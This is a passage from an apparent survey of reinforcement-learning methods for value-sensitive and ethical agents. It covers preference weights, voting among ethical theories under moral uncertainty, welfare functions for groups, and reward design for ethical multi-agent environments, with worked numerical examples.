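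Weights are also an unreliable way to control a trained agent. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents trained to take the weights as an input. The researchers tried 30 sets of weights and measured whether raising the weight on an objective raised the reward for it, on a scale from −1 (the opposite happened) to 1 (it always did). In the game Tetris, the three objectives scored between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, one objective scored −0.66, so a user who asked for more of it would generally have got less. In a third game, one objective scored 0.06, so its weight had almost no effect. Standard measures of performance did not reveal these failures.

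The result comes from one algorithm in three games, and poorly designed rewards may partly explain it. It still supports Chaput's case for showing people actions. A mistaken weight can change an agent's behaviour without anyone noticing, whereas the user can see how much energy an action would take from the grid. The predicted effects on the four values are estimates in both cases.

People can also choose between whole policies. *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) describes a method in which the user picks a favourite policy after each round of training, and the algorithm then searches only for policies that improve on it. The user does not have to set weights and is not interrupted during use. In tests with artificial users, the method found a suitable policy faster than one without feedback when the user cared mostly about one objective, but it could get stuck on a mediocre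 policy. A user who picks a policy by its overall results also does not see the evenings on which it sacrifices comfort.

Looking at single cases matters because a good average can hide bad results in some of them. *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commuter who wants a minimum of both speed and comfort. A car that maximised speed for half the year and comfort for the other half would meet both minimums on average but fail one of them every day. The thresholds in QSOM-MORL have a milder form of this problem, because Q-values are averages over possible outcomes. An action can reach 0.8 by satisfying a value completely four times out of five and not at all the fifth time.

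Users may also change their minds. A stored answer is technically simple to replace, but the agent's actions stay fixed once it is in use, so it cannot respond to a new battery or a revised judge until someone retrains it. Deschamps and colleagues address changing preferences with a single network that adapts to each new preference, including ones with thresholds. They tested it on standard benchmark problems, not on moral choices.

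### A conflict within one household

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a review that Chaput co-wrote, credits QSOM-MORL with putting the user at the centre, but not with following norms or taking other agents into account. Both gaps matter on a shared grid, where a resident can set the threshold for inclusiveness to 0 and so tell the agent to accept actions that leave the neighbours cold. Even considerate residents can clash. If two households choose comfort on an evening when the grid can heat only one of them, each has settled its own dilemma, but they still need a way to decide who gets the energy.

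## Ethical theories as sub-agents competing to control one agent

A single person can be unsure which ethical theory is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts. Someone who is 60% sure of utilitarianism and 40% sure of a theory that forbids causing harm still has to act, and so does a robot that acts for them. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman treat this as a multi-agent problem. Each theory has its own learner with its own reward, and the learners vote at every step on what a single agent does.

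A theory's credence is the degree of belief in it, and the credences of all the theories add up to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman assume that the designer fixes the credences, for instance by surveying the people affected.

### Why adding up theories needs a common scale

The simplest method is to add up the theories' scores for each action, weighting each score by the credence in that theory. Philosophers call the score the action's "choice-worthiness" and the method "maximising expected choice-worthiness". *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) combines models of separate theories in this way.

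A problem appears when the theories measure different things. In the "double trolley" of Ecoffet and Lehman, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. The agent can push a large man into its path, switch it to a track where two people stand, or do nothing. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing someone as worse than redirecting the trolley. With four people on the main track, the scores are:

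| Theory | Push | Switch | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

With equal credences, the weighted sums are −2.5, −1.5 and −2, so the agent should pull the switch. But a designer could just as well have written the deontological scores as −40, −10 and 0. These scores express the same preferences, but they change the sums to −20.5, −6 and −2, so the agent should do nothing. Nothing in either theory determines how many people would have to be harmed to be as bad as one forbidden push, so there is no obvious way to choose between the two versions.

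Large numbers also cause trouble when they accurately represent a theory. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a human. Under expected choice-worthiness, this theory could dominate the decisions of someone who thinks it almost certainly false, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

It is still disputed whether such theories lack a common scale or have one that is hard to find. If they have one, researchers could work out the exchange rate from people's judgments of many cases. Ecoffet and Lehman mention this option but assume for their own methods that there is no common scale.

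### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed a way to avoid the exchange rate. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, trade support on different issues and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism would live mostly for themselves but donate some income to a cause utilitarians consider extremely important. The utilitarian delegates would get this concession by giving way on everything else.

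Newberry and Ord illustrate the idea with a diner named Kira. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. If she followed her most credible theory, she would order the pork pie, which is wrong under the other three theories, and those together have 60% of her credence. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order linguine with clams, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think a parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, which few delegates would rank first but none would strongly oppose.

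The parliament works only if a majority has a reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. A party with 51% of the seats then fears losing almost half the time and looks for a compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so an option with little support is never chosen by luck.

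Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament can make a person's choices cyclic, since two-thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Settling every decision of a lifetime in one bargain would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result. The model also does not specify the bargaining rules, whereas a learning algorithm needs an exact voting rule.

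### What no voting rule can do

A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits the choice of rule. Ecoffet and Lehman state it with three conditions:

- Non-dictatorship: the result does not always follow one theory chosen in advance.
- Pareto efficiency: if every theory prefers A to B, the agent does not choose B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the agent chooses A over B, adding a new option C does not make it choose B.

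No deterministic voting rule satisfies all three conditions when there are at least three options, so a designer has to decide which condition to give up.

Real lotteries would avoid this problem, but Ecoffet and Lehman reject them for an agent that acts repeatedly. Suppose an agent has 0.1% credence in a theory under which it should shut down the internet forever. If a lottery decides its action at every step, the agent will almost certainly shut down the internet eventually.

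### Nash voting

The first of their two methods gives every theory the same amount of voting power to spend. It works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, each theory's voter receives the same budget.
2. At each step, each voter gives every action a positive or negative number. Larger numbers cost more, in proportion to their size.
3. If a voter overspends, the program scales its votes down to what it has left, and it has no votes for the rest of the episode.
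4. The program multiplies all votes by the credences and adds them up, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.
5. Each voter learns to maximise its own theory's choice-worthiness over the episode.

The voters are two neural networks that train against each other for 10 million steps, with the aim of reaching a Nash equilibrium. The credences and the number of people on the track vary during training, and the networks receive both as inputs. A designer who changes their mind about the theories can therefore change the credences without retraining the agent.

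The credences scale the votes rather than the budgets so that splitting a theory into versions that agree on a case doesn't change the result. Suppose instead that the credences set the budgets, with 0.4 for deontology and 0.6 for utilitarianism, and that each vote uses up budget equal to the square of its size. The largest possible votes are then 0.63 for deontology and 0.77 for utilitarianism, so utilitarianism wins. If a philosopher splits deontology into two versions that agree on this case, each gets a budget of 0.2 and can cast a vote of 0.45. Together they outvote utilitarianism, although nobody's beliefs about what to do have changed.

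### Why Nash voting never compromised

Ecoffet and Lehman tested the method on small grids where the agent walks to a switch or pushes a man onto the track. In the classic trolley problem, the agent can either divert the trolley from a group to a single bystander or do nothing. The larger the group, the less credence in utilitarianism should be needed to justify diverting the trolley. Under Nash voting, the size of the group made no difference, and the theory with the higher credence always won. Because the episode had only one decision, each voter used its whole budget on it, even when it had little at stake.

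When an episode contained two trolley problems and the voters did not yet know how many people the second would involve, they learned to save votes if the first group was small. This made the agent somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

In the double trolley problem, Nash voting chose either to push or to do nothing, and almost never chose the switch. If utilitarianism has a credence of 0.55 and its voter spends its whole budget of 1 on pushing, pushing gets 0.55. The deontological voter can lower that total or raise another action's total, but its whole budget is worth only 0.45. Pushing therefore stays at least 0.10 ahead of both alternatives however the deontological voter divides its budget, so the utilitarian voter gets its first choice and has no reason to compromise.

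Bostrom's parliament avoids this because its delegates can make deals and believe that they might lose, while Nash voters can do neither. Uncertainty about the opponent had an effect similar to that of the imagined lottery, but weaker. In one experiment, the voters trained without knowing which of three theories they faced, and the agent sometimes pulled the switch.

### Variance voting

The other method does not let the voters choose their votes. The program reads each theory's preferences from its Q-values and puts them on a common scale. Let μ_i(s) be the average of theory i's Q-values over the k actions available in situation s. The variance measures how far the Q-values spread around that average:

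σ_i² = average over situations of [ (1/k) · Σ_a (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s))² ]

The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

Σ_i C_i · (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i

where C_i is the theory's credence. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero for a theory that is indifferent to everything. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies σ_i by ten, so the choice of units no longer matters.

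There is a more principled reason to use the variance. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) summarises a result by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord that, under fairly strong assumptions of ignorance about the preferences, this scaling makes every party equally likely to change which option wins. Ecoffet and Lehman also derive their formula from Nash voting. If voters must report their true preferences and may choose only the scale and the zero point, they centre their scores on the average to save votes, then enlarge them until the budget runs out. When each vote uses up the budget in proportion to its square and the sequence of situations is fixed, this amounts to dividing by σ_i.

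The double trolley with four people on the track shows how the formula works. If it is the only decision, the standard deviations σ are 1.25 for utilitarianism and 1.70 for deontology.

| | Push | Switch | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, rescaled | 1.07 | 0.27 | −1.34 |
| Deontological, rescaled | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Total, equal credences | −0.15 | 0.33 | −0.18 |
| Total, 0.7 utilitarian | 0.34 | 0.30 | −0.64 |

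With equal credences, the agent pulls the switch, which is neither theory's first choice but is acceptable to both. It does so at any credence in utilitarianism between about 0.27 and 0.69, and at 0.7 it pushes the man. In the grid experiments, the agent using variance voting also chose the switch when the credences were fairly similar, and did so more often as the group on the track grew.

### How the agent responds to stakes

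Averaging over situations lets the formula reflect how much is at stake in each decision. The classic trolley problem has only two options, so if the program rescaled each decision separately, utilitarianism would always score 1 for the switch and −1 for doing nothing, whether there were two people on the track or ten. The agent would then be as insensitive to the stakes as it is under Nash voting.

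In the experiments, the number of people varied evenly between 1 and 10. Treating this as a single decision gives a standard deviation of about 2.6 for utilitarianism, which the program uses whatever the size of the group. The gap between the two options under utilitarianism is then 0.38 for two people and 3.46 for ten, while under deontology it is always 2. The agent therefore needs a credence in utilitarianism of 0.84 to pull the switch for two people, but only 0.37 for ten.

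The agent's choice in one situation also depends on which other situations it faces. If the double trolley is no longer the only decision and the group varies from 1 to 10, the standard deviation for utilitarianism rises from 1.25 to about 2.3. With a group of four, the agent then chooses the switch at credences in utilitarianism between 0.40 and 0.80, so an agent with a credence of 0.7 no longer pushes. A designer who added a few disasters to the training environment would weaken utilitarianism in all the ordinary cases without changing its credence.

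### An option that nobody wants

Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate a version of this problem by adding a "doomsday" action to the classic trolley problem. The action scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, so it ranks last under both, and the agent never takes it. But adding it makes the agent let the trolley hit the group in many cases where it previously pulled the switch.

If we again treat the problem as one decision, the new action makes the standard deviation about 54 times as large for utilitarianism and nine times as large for deontology. Most of utilitarianism's influence then goes toward opposing a disaster that was never going to happen, which leaves little for the trolley decision. With ten people on the track, the credence utilitarianism needs to win rises from 0.37 to about 0.78.

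A program could delete every option that all the theories reject. But it would have to restore the doomsday option if a third theory favoured it, even if that theory had only a tiny credence. Nash voting was not affected in this experiment because its voters did not need to use votes on an action that no rival supported.

Variance voting thus violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem. It satisfies Pareto efficiency, because an action that every theory prefers has a higher value in every term of the sum. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting satisfies independence but violates Pareto efficiency, though they have not proved it. They recommend neither method over the other and suggest that the better choice may depend on the theories and the setting.

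### Learning when others share the controls

Voting over a sequence of actions raises a problem that does not arise with single choices. In another trolley problem, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. Lying is morally neutral under utilitarianism and mildly wrong under deontology. Lying and then not pushing is bad under both theories, because the agent breaks a rule and saves nobody.

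The usual Q-learning update leads to exactly this result in many cases. It assumes that the learner will take its own best action in the next step, so the utilitarian learner expects to push and votes strongly for the lie. In the next step the deontological learner outvotes it. Ecoffet and Lehman call the mistake an illusion of control. Their remedy is to update each theory's Q-value with the action that the shared agent will really take:

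Q_i(s, a) ← moves towards W_i + γ · Q_i(s′, a′)

Here W_i is theory i's choice-worthiness for the current step, and a′ is the action that wins the next vote, except when the agent occasionally explores at random during training. With this rule, the agent stopped telling the useless lie, except for rare errors near the point where the decision changes.

Variance voting does not always settle on a stable choice. Suppose two theories with equal credence disagree about which of two paths to take. On the first path, the second theory has more at stake in the next decision, so its variance is higher and its votes count for less. The first theory then wins and sends the agent down the other path, where the positions are reversed, so the agent keeps switching between the two. An agent that took each path half the time would be stable, but the tested version of variance voting always picks one action.

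The trolley results are best read as illustrations, because each comes from a single training run and Nash voting was often unstable. For the unstable experiments, Ecoffet and Lehman showed the moment in training that they judged closest to an equilibrium. With squared vote costs, Nash voting produced some compromises in the double trolley but also useless lies in the guard problem, and they attribute both to unstable training.

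### Credences that change with the context

So far each theory has had the same credence in every situation. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise a related objection to agents that rank their moral values in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation a promise might matter more than welfare. Fixed credences allow for differences in stakes, but they still give a theory the same authority whether it handles a case well or badly.

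Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let the credence in each ethical theory depend on the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a country under blockade can save only one of two rooms, one holding scarce insulin and the other an unconscious patient. The utilitarian case for saving the insulin rests on a forecast that the blockade will last, which the robot has little time or computing power to check. A rule to help anyone in immediate danger needs no forecast. Szabo and Modgil argue that the robot should therefore trust utilitarianism less in this case, even if most people favour it in general.

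A number between 0 and 1 represents how suitable a theory is for judging a particular action in the current context. For each action, the program multiplies each theory's credence by its suitability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and its suitability for judging the left room is 0.1, its credence for that room falls to 0.13.

This can break the weak Pareto principle, which almost every voting rule respects. The principle requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking does too. In another version of the example, the robot gives credence to two kinds of utilitarianism. Under act utilitarianism, it always calculates consequences, while under two-level utilitarianism, it follows a rule if one applies and calculates consequences only if none does. Two-level utilitarianism includes a rule about saving lives,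 which covers the right room but not the left.

| | Act utilitarianism | Two-level utilitarianism | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Left room: suitability | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Left room: new credence | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Left room: score | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Right room: suitability | 0.1 | 1 | |
| Right room: new credence | 0.13 | 0.87 | |
| Right room: score | 0 | 3 | 2.61 |

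Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot goes to the right one. Szabo and Modgil prove that a class of methods, including expected choice-worthiness, can produce such reversals. They assume only that one theory scores the worse action higher than another theory scores the better one. The method chooses the worse action if, in some context, nearly all the credence for the worse action is on the first theory and nearly all the credence for the better action is on the second.

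Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, a theory that gives low scores contributes most of the left room's assessment, and one that gives high scores contributes most of the right room's. They conclude that the reversal is acceptable and that the unanimity principle is less secure than it looks.

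The comparison explains how the reversal happens, but it is less convincing as a defence. Adding 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores would not change its preferences, but the totals would become 4 for the left room and 3 for the right, and the reversal would disappear. With fixed credences, such a shift raises both totals equally, so it does not affect the choice. When each action has its own set of credences, the result depends on each theory's zero point as well as the size of its units, so the method needs even more comparability between theories than ordinary expected choice-worthiness does. Subtracting each theory's average score, as variance voting does, would also send this robot to the left room.

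### Beyond trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman called more complex environments an important next step, and suggested adding the interests of minor characters to existing video games. Later work has mostly kept the tasks small and changed how the theories are combined. In their trolley benchmark, Rosen and colleagues rank the norms strictly and give them no credences. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) also ranks its theories but allows ties, and settles conflicts between them by argument instead of a vote.

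*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) used a language model to produce the moral reward, so no designer had to write one for each theory. The agent first learned its practical task. GPT-4o-mini was then given a description of each situation and rated how strongly it would favour each action from five ethical outlooks: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. The program merged the five sets of ratings into a reward for further training, with a penalty for straying too far from what the agent had already learned.

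In one task, still set on a grid, a robot fetches milk from a room with five crying babies and six sleeping ones. It has to reach the milk quickly, comfort the crying babies on the way and not wake the others. The agent learned this almost perfectly, though a simple handwritten reward of 1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one did better. Some failures had nothing to do with ethics. The language model would state that a sleeping baby lay to the right and still recommend going right because that led towards the milk, even though going up did too.

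The other task was a toy driving simulator with five lanes, in which a car must avoid collisions, change lanes rarely and pick up elderly people trapped in other vehicles. These goals conflict more often, and Dubey and colleagues report that their agent balanced them much better than the alternatives, including the handwritten reward. This suggests the approach is most useful when a designer can't easily tell how to weigh the goals.

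However, the method used to merge the five outlooks does not base a theory's influence on its credence. The method comes from engineering, where it combines sensor readings, and it gives a source less weight the more it disagrees with the others. A thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken. But the method also gives less weight to an ethical outlook that disagrees with the other four, even though that outlook may reflect a moral consideration they omit.

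## Combining different agents' values into a joint outcome

When two households want the last of the grid's energy on a cold evening, both will live with the same outcome, so consulting each resident separately won't decide who gets it. Someone who controls the outcome can choose it using a rule that ranks outcomes for the whole group. If nobody controls it, the agents will settle into whatever equilibrium they find, although a designer may be able to change the rewards so that they find a better one.

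### Sum, product and worst-off

A welfare function ranks outcomes for a group from the utilities of its members, where a utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one person. The utilitarian function adds the utilities up. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies them. The worst-off rule, or maximin, looks only at the person who does worst in each outcome and picks the outcome where that person does best. It is associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Suppose three people have to choose among three options:

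| Option | Utilities | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1, 5 | 16 | 50 | 1 |
| B | 6, 3, 5 | 14 | 90 | 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

No option dominates another, so all three lie on the Pareto front, and each rule picks a different one. Moving from A to B lowers the first person's utility by 4 and raises the second person's by 2, so the sum falls. The product rises because the second person's utility triples while the first person's falls by 40%. The worst-off rule would still pick C if A gave the first person a utility of 1,000.

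If the second person had used a scale from 0 to 100 while the others used 0 to 10, that person's utilities would be ten times as large. The sums would become 25, 41 and 48, so C would now have the highest sum. The products would all be ten times as large, so B would still have the highest product. Under the worst-off rule, the lowest utilities would become 5, 5 and 4, so C would drop from first place to last. The same comparability problem arises between ethical theories within a single agent, but here the numbers belong to people, who may have reasons to choose a large scale.

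The product's ranking also depends on where each person's zero lies. If 10 is added to each of the second person's utilities, the products become 550, 390 and 224, and A wins. Adding a constant never affects the sum's ranking. Nash measured each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement. This fixes the zero, but it also lets bargaining power affect the result. Suppose that without an agreement the three people would get 5, 0 and 4. The gains are then 5, 1 and 1 under A, with a product of 5, and 1, 3 and 1 under B, with a product of 3. Under C, the first person would be worse off than with no agreement. A therefore wins, because the first person has a good alternative to an agreement. On the grid, that person might be the household with the biggest battery.

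The three rules all come from one formula, which Wei and colleagues used for pairs of agents and which extends to any number of people. Its exponent ρ sets the preference for equality. With equal weights, ρ = 1 ranks options as the sum does, values close to 0 rank them as the product does, and very negative values rank them by the worst-off person. In the first table, A wins when ρ is above about 0.5, B wins when it is between about −2.5 and 0.5, and C wins when it is lower. A designer can therefore ask people how much they would give up to help someone poorer, which is easier to discuss than whether to be a utilitarian.

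### Welfare over many evenings

Learning agents produce a stream of outcomes, and a designer has to decide when to apply the welfare function. Suppose the grid can heat only one of two homes each evening, and a warm home scores 1 and a cold home scores 0. The product of the two scores is 0 each evening whichever home gets the heat, so an agent rewarded evening by evening has no reason to take turns. Taking turns over two evenings gives each home a total of 1, and the product of the totals is 1. Tossing a coin each evening also gives each home a total of 1 on average, but half the time one home gets the heat both evenings and the product is 0, so the average product is 0.5.

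The sum avoids this difficulty because the total is the same whether one adds across people or across evenings first. Under the other rules, the agent has to remember who was cold yesterday, and each extra thing it has to remember increases the number of situations it has to learn about.

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built the worst-off rule into agents that learn norms, which are patterns of behaviour that become common in a society. In a simulated harvest, each agent pursues its own goals but also considers how its actions affect whoever is worst off. Compared with agents without the rule, these agents developed norms that left the worst-off member better off and led to higher overall welfare and a fairer distribution. This result is useful because the rule could easily have protected one agent by making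 the rest worse off.

The minimum reward across agents is hard to learn from. If three agents have 1, 1 and 9 units, and the richest gives one unit to one of the others, the result is 2, 1 and 8. The minimum is still 1, so a reward based only on the minimum gives no credit for this transfer, even though a second transfer to the other poor agent would raise the minimum to 2. A common fix is to break ties by comparing the next-worst-off agent, and then the next. Rawls also intended his principle of favoring the worst-off for the basic institutions of a society, not for each act of its members. Applying it to every action demands more of an agent, which must also know how well off everyone else is.

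### When each agent weighs several objectives in its own way

A welfare function needs someone who can carry out its choice. *MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents that work for different people or organisations, where there may be no such person. If Alice's agent and Bob's agent disagree, neither owner has authority over the other's agent. The two sides can reach an agreement, follow an arbitration policy they accepted beforehand, or go to an arbiter they both accept. If they do none of these, the outcome is whatever the agents' policies jointly produce.

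When each agent has a single reward, the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium, but it is less clear what to predict when each agent has several objectives. In the survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) sort settings by whether the agents receive the same vector of rewards and whether they value those vectors in the same way. If the agents share both the rewards and the way of valuing them, the group can be treated as one decision-maker, and the useful solution is a set of policies that contains the best one for any priorities the group might turn out to have. If a society uses a welfare function to decide between individuals, the problem is to design rules under which they will act well. If everyone values the results in their own way and nobody decides for them, the solutions are equilibria, or coalitions that no member wants to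 leave.

Those equilibria may not exist. Rădulescu and co-authors have shown this with a small game, retold here with a shared battery. Two agents each devote 0, 1 or 2 units of the battery's charge to comfort. If the total is x, both receive the same vector, x for comfort and 4 − x for sustainability. One agent's owner wants balance and values the result at x · (4 − x). The other owner prefers almost any specialisation to a compromise and values it at x² + (4 − x)².

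If both owners judge every evening separately, one equilibrium is for the balancing agent to always contribute 1 and the specialising agent to toss a coin between 0 and 2. The total is then 1 or 3, and neither agent can do better by changing its policy alone.

Now suppose both owners judge the average over the year. If the specialising agent tosses a coin, the average total is 2, the perfect balance its owner dislikes most. It would do better to contribute 0 every evening, which brings the average down to 1. But then the balancing agent would raise its contribution to 2 and restore the balance, the specialising agent would switch to 2 as well, and so on without end. No pair of policies is stable, even if the agents choose randomly, because whatever average the specialising agent contributes, the balancing agent can bring the average total to exactly 2, and the specialising agent can then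 always move it away from 2.

The two versions have the same rewards and preferences and differ only in when the owners apply those preferences. The same distinction arose for the single commuter whose car alternated between speed and comfort, but with several agents it can determine whether a stable outcome exists. A designer who sees agents cycling should therefore check what their owners are averaging before blaming the algorithm. If every owner uses a weighted sum, the timing makes no difference, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. Each agent then effectively has a single reward, and a finite game with single rewards always has an equilibrium if agents may randomise. Learning agents can still cycle without reaching it, as they often do in rock-paper-scissors.

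### Changing the rewards just enough

Some equilibria are bad, such as mutual defection. A designer who cannot choose the outcome may still control the environment, for example by fining some acts or rewarding others. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar have worked out how large such rewards need to be. In *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies* (2022), they aim for an environment where all the agents learn to behave ethically while still pursuing their own objectives.

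Their method has two steps. The designer first writes two rewards for each agent, one for its individual objective and one for an ethical objective. The ethical reward can both penalise breaches of a requirement and praise good acts. The designer then merges the two into a single reward, a step called ethical embedding:

R = R_individual + w · R_ethical

This is an ordinary weighted sum, and the only difficult part is choosing w. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the single-agent version, in which the weight must ensure that every optimal policy is also ethically optimal while interfering with the agent's learning as little as possible.

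An example shows how the weight follows from the policies available. Suppose an agent gathers more apples than it needs and can put some in a box for others. It has three policies:

| Policy | Individual total | Ethical total | Merged total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Donate now and then | 9 | 3 | 9 + 3w |
| Donate the whole surplus | 6 | 5 | 6 + 5w |

Donating the whole surplus beats keeping everything once w is above 0.8. But it beats donating now and then only when 2w is greater than 3, so w has to be above 1.5. At w = 1 the totals are 10, 12 and 11, and the agent settles for the half-measure. In general, if π* is the most ethical policy, the weight has to satisfy

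w > (V_ind(π) − V_ind(π*)) / (V_eth(π*) − V_eth(π))

for every less ethical policy π, where V_ind and V_eth are the two totals. The numerator is what the agent gains for itself by behaving worse, and the denominator is how much worse it behaves. Policies that are never the best choice under any weight can be ignored, which shortens the search considerably.

Tennant and colleagues added a fixed penalty to the game reward, which would fail if the payoffs grew large enough. Here the designer calculates the size of the ethical reward from how much an agent could gain by acting unethically.

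With several agents, each agent's incentive to depart from its ethical policy depends on what the others do. One can hold the others to their ethical policies, calculate the weight on the ethical objective that each agent needs, and use the largest. No agent then gains by departing alone from the ethical joint policy, so that policy is a Nash equilibrium of the modified game. Rodríguez Soto, López Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Multi-Agent Environments*, identify a family of games, called ethical multi-objective Markov games, in which agents can be formally guaranteed to learn ethical behaviour. They describe the agents as learning to give the ethical objective priority over their individual ones.

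One illustration of the process uses the moral value of beneficence and a version of the Gathering Game, in which agents collect apples. The agents learned to compensate for inequalities between them. None of them had to value beneficence beforehand, because the environment gave them an incentive to act beneficently.

A weight on the ethical reward that makes the ethical policy an equilibrium may be too small to make it the only one. In the stag hunt described earlier, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium without any ethical reward, so a calculation that assumes ethical partners would give a weight of zero. Yet pairs of selfish agents often ended in mutual defection. Against a defector, an agent receives 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. If the ethical reward is 1 for each act of cooperation, the weight has to exceed 1 before defection stops being a stable choice. A designer who wants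 to make sure that agents reach good behaviour should therefore calculate the weight against badly behaved partners too.

The calculation also requires knowing what each agent wants and how much. If the owner of the apple-gathering agent valued apples twice as highly, the weight would have to be above 3, and with a weight just above 1.5 the agent would go back to donating only occasionally. The guarantee also depends on the learning algorithm getting close enough to the optimal policy, which is hard to ensure when all the agents are learning at once. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, replace the exact calculation with an approximate one based on deep learning so that the method can handle larger problems. Mayoral-Macau (2025), in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, sets a more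 ambitious goal, an environment that agents cannot manipulate and that guides them to ethical behaviour whatever algorithm they use. That would matter a great deal in practice, because the designer of a shared grid or marketplace usually doesn't write the agents that use it.

Agents can jointly cause harm that none of them would cause alone. For example, a warehouse corridor may become dangerous only when several robots use it at once. Penalizing all of them would punish robots that contributed little to the danger. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) describes a way to base each agent's penalty on its contribution. The agents first plan their own tasks and ignore side effects. A monitor then measures the harm from their joint behaviour, and a program estimates each agent's contribution by simulating what would have happened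 if that agent had acted differently. The agents then plan again with penalties based on these estimates. Changing the policies of only the agents that contributed most was enough to reduce the harm significantly. Rustagi leaves to future work the case where agents with different priorities interfere with each other.

The deeper limit of ethical environments is that they take the ethical objective as given. The Gathering Game steers every agent towards beneficence. If half the agents thought that charity breeds dependence, designers could calculate the weight just as precisely, and the environment would still steer everyone the same way. Environment design resolves conflicts between self-interest and an agreed value, but it needs another method to resolve conflicts between values.

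### Who gets an agent

Every method so far starts from a list of agents that somebody chose. If two friends' agents negotiate over whether to post a group photograph, a third person in the picture who has no agent has no say. The product rule and the worst-off rule protect only people whose utilities are in the calculation.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats this problem as one of three separate ways a system can be misaligned, along with badly specified objectives and unequal information. A system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent yet still serve one group at the expense of others. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where the communities most affected are least able to correct the model, and better learning algorithms would not help them.

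One response is to give the missing parties an agent. *Fair Agents* (2026) proposes this for systems that recommend products or content, with separate agents advocating for different stakeholders and methods from social choice theory combining their preferences. Its evaluation plan sensibly includes qualitative studies of how stakeholders see the result, since an agent designed without consulting a group reflects only the designer's guess about what that group wants. Someone still has to decide which groups count as stakeholders, though the proposal makes that choice more visible. LaCroix concludes that the decision belongs in institutions where affected people can contest it.

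Representation can also go wrong when everyone is nominally included. The simulated neighbourhood of Chaput and colleagues has one learner per building, so a school with hundreds of pupils counts as one agent, just as a person living alone does. This is convenient for simulation, but it is hard to defend as a principle for sharing heat.

### Whether copies count twice

Software is easy to copy, so an owner might run several agents to try to gain more influence over the outcome. In the first table, suppose the second person registers four agents instead of one. The sums become 19 for A, 23 for B and 24 for C, so the winner under the sum rule changes from A to C, the option that person likes best. The product rule is also vulnerable. If the first person runs three agents, the products are 5,000 for A, 3,240 for B and 1,024 for C, and A replaces B as the winner. The worst-off rule is unaffected,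 because repeating a number does not change which number is lowest.

It seems clear that copies of an agent made to gain an advantage should not count. The simplest remedy is to give each person equal weight and divide it among all their agents. Ecoffet and Lehman had a similar aim when they made sure that splitting an ethical theory into versions that agree would not change the vote. Dividing weight by person requires a reliable record of who owns which agent. A closed household system could keep such a record, but keeping one in an open market would be difficult. An organisation can also split itself into subsidiaries more easily than a person can acquire a second identity.

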